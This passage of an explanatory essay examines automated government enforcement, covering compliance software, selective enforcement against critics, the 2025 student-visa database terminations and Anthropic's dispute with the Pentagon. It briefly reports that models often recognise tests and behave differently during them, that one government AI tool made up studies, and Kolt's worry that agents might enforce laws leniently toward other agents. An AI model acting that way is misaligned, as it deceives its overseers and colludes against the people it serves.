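Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher and wrongly reported more breaches. Their accuracy fell as much as if 50% to 95% of the training examples had been thrown away.

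The models were small image and text classifiers that learned the rules entirely from those examples. A current language model can read the rule itself, so the result may not apply to it. But an agency could recreate the problem by having an agent fill in a checklist of facts and a simple program assign penalties based on the checklist. The agency could check for this by testing the whole system on cases that people had judged against the actual rule.

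### What are governments already using?

Several governments used AI for inspections and fraud work in 2025 and 2026, mostly to help staff choose or prepare cases.

The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025 and said it was already using the tool to identify high-priority inspection targets. That December it made AI agents available to all employees for multi-step work, including inspections and compliance, though using them was optional. Employees had told CNN in July that Elsa sometimes made up studies. A made-up study does less harm if it leads an inspector to the wrong factory than if it ends up in a case file.

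In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, went further towards applying a standard by starting a trial in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide, usually before treatment, whether certain procedures are "reasonable and necessary". A clinician must approve any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they gain from refusals, much as camera operators can gain from tickets.

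In September 2025, Britain's government announced a tool that checks draft policies for weaknesses fraudsters could exploit. It may prevent some fraud, but it doesn't catch people who commit fraud.

Local code enforcement deals with problems such as overgrown gardens and dumped rubbish. Some American cities have mounted cameras on rubbish trucks and other vehicles, and use image recognition from companies such as City Detect to flag properties. These systems are closer to traffic cameras than to agents, since an officer still investigates each case and decides what to do.

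Medicare's plan for auditing private insurers was much more ambitious. Medicare pays these insurers more for sicker patients, and auditors check whether medical records support the diagnoses. In May 2025 officials said they would increase audits from about 60 a year to roughly 550, using software to flag unsupported diagnoses, and expand the team of medical coders who check those flags from 40 to about 2,000. In September a federal judge in Texas struck down a rule that would have helped the government recover much larger sums from the audits. The announcement is therefore evidence of what officials wanted to do and how many people they thought they would need, but not of a working system.

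### When obeying the rules becomes cheap too

After the January 2025 wildfires, Los Angeles County offered people rebuilding their homes a tool from the software company Archistar that checks plans against building rules before staff review them. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to do many such tasks cheaply and without much supervision. It could follow changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, train staff and file reports. According to a study they cite, the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

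Paperwork is only part of the cost of obeying a rule. A restaurant still has to pay its cook the wage that software calculates, and a factory still has to fit a filter to its chimney after software writes the emissions report. Automated compliance should therefore prevent many accidental breaches but far fewer profitable ones. A café owner who misread the overtime rules would also deserve less sympathy if a free tool could have explained them.

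Paul Ohm, a law professor, expects AI to bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of that cost will remain. An agent can't guard a building, replace a test that requires human participants, or shorten a six-month waiting period.

One proposal, the "automatability trigger", would have some new rules take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. The proposal's example is a law against exporting AI models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The law would come into force a month after the US commerce secretary decided that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every firm, and have false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1%.

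If only one in 100 models were dangerous, about half the flags from even that good a test would be wrong. O'Keefe and Frazier would require a readable summary with each result so that people could check it.

A trigger keeps a costly rule from starting too early, but it could also delay the rule for too long. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous AI could arrive before the software needed to comply with the law. The official who decides whether the test is good enough also gains a lot of power. A commerce secretary who disliked the law could delay it by repeatedly finding fault with the test.

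The proposal is meant for AI regulation, but it would also suit some old rules that machines have made easier to enforce. Fresno, for example, could have delayed its automatic water fines until every household could get a free text message when its use reached 250 gallons an hour. People could then have turned off the sprinklers or found a leak before reaching the 300-gallon limit.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that use approved compliance software properly. Regulators might inspect them less often, or presume they had obeyed the law unless there was evidence against them. A firm would lose this protection if it gave the software false or incomplete information. But an error in popular software could put thousands of firms in breach at once while regulators were focused on other firms.

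The legal scholar Susan Morse has suggested dealing with such errors by enforcing the law against the software's maker instead of each user. Suppose a tax program misreads a deduction and 200,000 customers each underpay by $150. The tax agency could send 200,000 notices, or it could make one claim for $30 million against the company that wrote the program. The company is much better able to find the mistake and fix it for everyone.

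The maker would also have a reason to avoid any deduction the agency might question, even if the customer was entitled to it, so customers would need a way to override the program and argue their own case. And the maker couldn't reasonably be held responsible for a builder who didn't tell the program about his cash jobs, so the agency would still need auditors to find those jobs.

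## Who gains power when enforcement needs few people?

In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of President Richard Nixon's political opponents and told him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, then locked the list in a safe and took no action. The plan failed because it depended on officials who refused to carry it out.

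Cheap detection could make a list like that more dangerous, because an investigator would be more likely to find a violation by everyone on it. If AI agents did the investigating, there might also be no person involved who could refuse to carry it out.

### The power to choose

Bambauer's worry about too many criminal laws also applies to small fines. Suppose each resident of a city breaks parking, rubbish and building rules 20 times a year, with a $100 fine for each breach. If officers catch one breach in 100, the average resident pays $20 a year. Suppose sensors then record every breach, but the city still penalises only one in 100 because voters wouldn't put up with more. The average resident still pays about $20, but an official who wants to punish a critic can bill her for all 20 breaches, or $2,000. She did break the rules, so she has little chance on appeal, and her fines hardly change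 the city's totals.

Officials can also gain power by sparing people. A builder who knows the city has recorded his violations but hasn't yet acted on them has good reason to stay friendly with the mayor.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt expects that AI agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Until then, Kolt thinks, automated enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the agents. An authoritarian government could use them to suppress dissent. A company that develops agents could have them enforce some laws and ignore others to suit its business. Agents might also enforce laws less strictly against other agents, for example by relaxing cryptocurrency rules so that those agents can trade online more freely.

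### Officials who can refuse

*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that authoritarian governments have needed many obedient people. In East Germany, 1% of the population worked as informants, on top of the secret police's full-time staff. Barak imagines the leaders of an AI-staffed tax agency ordering investigations of their political enemies. The AI agents wouldn't leak or disobey the order. Even an agent trained to behave well might not realise that somebody had picked the target for political reasons, because it may know only what is in the file, while a human auditor also reads the news.

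In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call agents that obey without regard for the law "AI henchmen". They warn that such agents may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees do.

The number of people involved in enforcement matters even if few of them are brave. If each official independently has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 100 officials but under 10% with five.

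Real officials don't decide independently, and a frightened or loyal workforce may follow orders for decades, as East Germany's did. Officials can also do harm by refusing to enforce the law, as the American prosecutors in Murray's history did when they ignored lynchings. Agents would therefore remove a check that often fails and that officials sometimes abuse, though it was the check that worked in 1972.

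American law still relies on government employees to report improper requests for enforcement. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president and most other senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular person, and any IRS employee who gets such a request must report it to the agency's watchdog. If an AI agent received the request instead, it would report it only if someone had designed it to do so.

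### Would records expose favouritism?

The best reply to the worry about selective enforcement is that a computer system can log every breach it finds and every decision not to act, and can apply the same threshold to everyone. An officer who lets a friend drive off usually leaves no record of it. Barak similarly argues that AI can increase oversight as well as surveillance.

Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 adults have signed a petition against the mayor, and the city penalises 500 people for minor breaches. If signers break the rules as often as everyone else, even-handed enforcement should penalise about five of them. If the log lists 50 signers, the mayor should explain why there are so many.

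But if the mayor wants to punish only the editor of the local paper, the editor will be one case among 500 and the totals will look normal. A record of who searched for the editor's name, and when, would be more useful than the totals, because it could show that an official looked her up before any sensor flagged her.

She would also have to get the log. In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that defendants who allege selective prosecution can't demand the government's files until they produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people. A defendant may need the files to find that evidence. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) explains that American law deliberately keeps many enforcement decisions away from judges so that they don't second-guess an agency's priorities. Much of the secrecy around automated government therefore comes from the law, so better software won't remove it.

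### Twenty employees and 1.3 million students

In 2025 a small team in the US government disrupted the lives of thousands of foreign students by checking one database against another. In mid-March the Department of Homeland Security began comparing about 1.3 million student visa records with the National Crime Information Center, a police database run by the FBI. The work took 10 to 20 employees, according to NBC News' *Trump administration reveals how it targeted thousands of international students on visas*.

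Andre Watson, a senior official in the department, described the search at a court hearing on 29 April. The search produced about 16,000 matches, and staff removed false ones to leave about 6,400, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Student Criminal Alien Initiative*. On those figures, about three in five of the original matches were wrong.

The department sent about 3,000 names to the State Department, according to *Immigration officials used criminal database for student visa terminations* (2025), a law firm's summary. The State Department then asked immigration officials to terminate the students' records in SEVIS, the government's system for tracking foreign students. In the transcript of the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025), the judge summarizes the emails between officials as one saying "here are the people" and another saying "get rid of them all".

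An entry in the police database doesn't mean that someone has committed a crime. One student, Ms Bushireddy, suspected that hers was for a shoplifting charge dismissed two years earlier, but the notice didn't identify the entry. She was one of thousands who lost their records without warning or any chance to respond, according to a 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

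Many of the students sued. Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, noted in a ruling quoted by Reason that most courts that considered their claims thought the students were likely to win. The government began restoring the records in late April 2025. It hasn't resumed the mass terminations, according to AIP, but the State Department revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly after encounters with the police. The government hasn't disclosed whether it still acts on simple database matches.

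The case is better evidence about small teams than about selective enforcement. The administration chose foreign students as a group, as part of a wider effort to increase deportations (Migration Information Source). But there is little sign that this search was designed to find particular critics, and it didn't require AI.

Checking the entries would not have been expensive either. Fifteen people could have reviewed all 6,400 matches in a little over five weeks, at half an hour per match. Instead, the names passed through two departments, and apparently neither looked properly at each student's case. Judges and lawyers stopped the process after many students had already been told to leave the country.

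### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If officials can no longer refuse, the company that supplies the AI still might. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused in a 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but they still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused two days later. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion that gives these dates. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in April that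 the refusal had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the country has to defend itself in ways that preserve its democratic values and that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, according to WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*. Earlier in the year, he warned that AI could let a government watch its whole population and detect dissent everywhere.

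The government held that elected leaders and the military should decide how the military uses its tools. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

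The two sides still had reason to disagree about surveillance, because "any lawful use" can cover a lot. American agencies can buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and software that combines those purchases could reveal a great deal about someone without anyone breaking the law.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her order stops the government from telling military contractors to cut unrelated business with Anthropic, but lets the Pentagon stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

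On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different procurement law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling was still in effect at the time.

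On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. That day, Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

For now, a supplier can refuse, but the Pentagon can replace it and bar contractors from using its product in work on military systems. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon during the dispute. Barak, who works for OpenAI, writes that both sides understand the contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of purchased data about Americans. But the contract doesn't cover domestic agencies such as the FBI or the immigration service, and Barak says the real test will be the safeguards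 OpenAI builds.

A supplier's veto has drawbacks even for people who share Anthropic's concerns. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another supplier might use the same power to protect its own business, as Kolt fears. A government could also avoid the veto by running an openly available model on its own computers.

### Who watches the officials?

Automated detection can also catch enforcers who break the rules. Supervisors in American police departments have time to watch only a small part of the body-camera footage their officers record. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials in which AI reviewed this footage at two large US police agencies.

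In one agency, which was under a consent decree (a court-supervised reform agreement), substandard professionalism fell significantly. In the other, which had no outside oversight, officers had more highly professional interactions. The paper calls these results "mixed but positive", which seems fair. Because each agency improved on a different measure, it's hard to predict what a third would gain. More courteous officers are worth having, but a change in professionalism is weak evidence that AI review would stop an officer from using unjustified force, and someone would still have to act on what the software found.

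Air pollution monitors in China provide more encouraging evidence that officials change what they enforce. Local officials there may be reluctant to punish polluting factories that provide jobs and tax revenue. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng studied what happened when the national government installed monitors that reported air quality in real time. They used the government's rules for assigning monitors to separate the monitors' effect from other differences between places.

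Where air monitors were installed, officials took more and better-targeted enforcement action against local firms, and pollution fell. The effect came from officials whose careers depended on their performance, and it was larger where they had less opportunity to manipulate the data. The monitors measured the air, not officials' activity, so officials couldn't improve the readings just by filing more paperwork.

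In both cases, however, superiors were monitoring their subordinates. The monitors gave China's national government more control over local officials but gave residents no control over the national government. A police chief who buys software to review officers' footage is unlikely to use it to review his own decisions. Monitoring the people at the top usually requires a court, a legislature or a watchdog that they can't overrule.

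### Which limits have governments tried?

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, to refuse illegal orders. An agent would serve its agency loyally, but only within the law. They consider this especially important in government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued. Current models can read ordinary statutes, so programmers wouldn't have to translate each law into code.

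O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Kolt reports that such instructions can improve compliance, but that models often recognise tests and behave differently during them, which makes their compliance hard to measure. A legal duty for government AI agents to follow the law, and a requirement to design them to do so, are still only proposals.

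An agent that refuses only illegal orders could have refused to average Robodebt claimants' incomes, if it had read the law correctly. It would help the newspaper editor much less, because fining her for a real breach is normally legal, and the agent couldn't tell that order from any other unless it knew why she was chosen. Such an agent is compatible with the Pentagon's request for "any lawful use" only as long as it agrees with the department's lawyers about the law, so it also matters who decides what the law allows.

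Publishing statistics on a disparity doesn't fix it. Since the 1990s, police in England and Wales have recorded the ethnicity of people they stop and search, and they still stop Black people at several times the rate of white people. But Elzayn and colleagues' work on tax audits, which used unpublished IRS data, led the agency to change how it chose people to audit. Letting researchers see individual records may therefore achieve more than publishing totals.

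Independent audits have documented serious failures, such as HMRC's decision to check payroll records only after it had stopped families' payments. Audits work less well when the government can remove the auditor. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from the inside. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

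Under a 2016 law, British intelligence agencies need a warrant approved by both a minister and a senior judge before they collect communications in bulk. A similar American rule might restrict what agencies can buy or collect, but it wouldn't have protected the foreign students unless it also covered searches of records the government already held.

Separating detection from charging is an older idea. In 1986 England and Wales created the Crown Prosecution Service so that the police would no longer prosecute the cases they had investigated. The police still issue most minor penalties themselves, and automation multiplies these penalties. Separation can also fail, as it did in the student case, where one department found the matches and another asked for the terminations. A second body is a useful check only if it has the time and duty to review each case and enough independence to say no.

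Engstrom is sceptical about much of this. He expects that for every horror story about automated government there is a success story, and complains that critics keep returning to Michigan's decade-old MiDAS system instead of studying a wider range of tools. He also questions whether remedies such as audits and impact assessments work. He warns that extra procedures can paralyse agencies, and that wealthy people are better at exploiting those procedures. He expects people to challenge most government AI under existing law, and wants lawyers to adapt that law to automated decisions.

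The student cases partly support him. The students relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside arbitrary government decisions, and they didn't need a new law about databases. But their case was strong because the government had acted on flimsy grounds. Someone whom an official singles out for a breach she really committed has a much weaker case.

A short deadline for penalising minor offences would make it harder for officials to use them against critics. In England, police who catch a speeding car on camera normally have to send a notice to its registered keeper within 14 days, or they can't prosecute. If cities had to penalise a recorded offence within a few weeks or delete the record, an official could still single out a critic for what she did this month, but couldn't keep years of her parking offences on file to use against her later.
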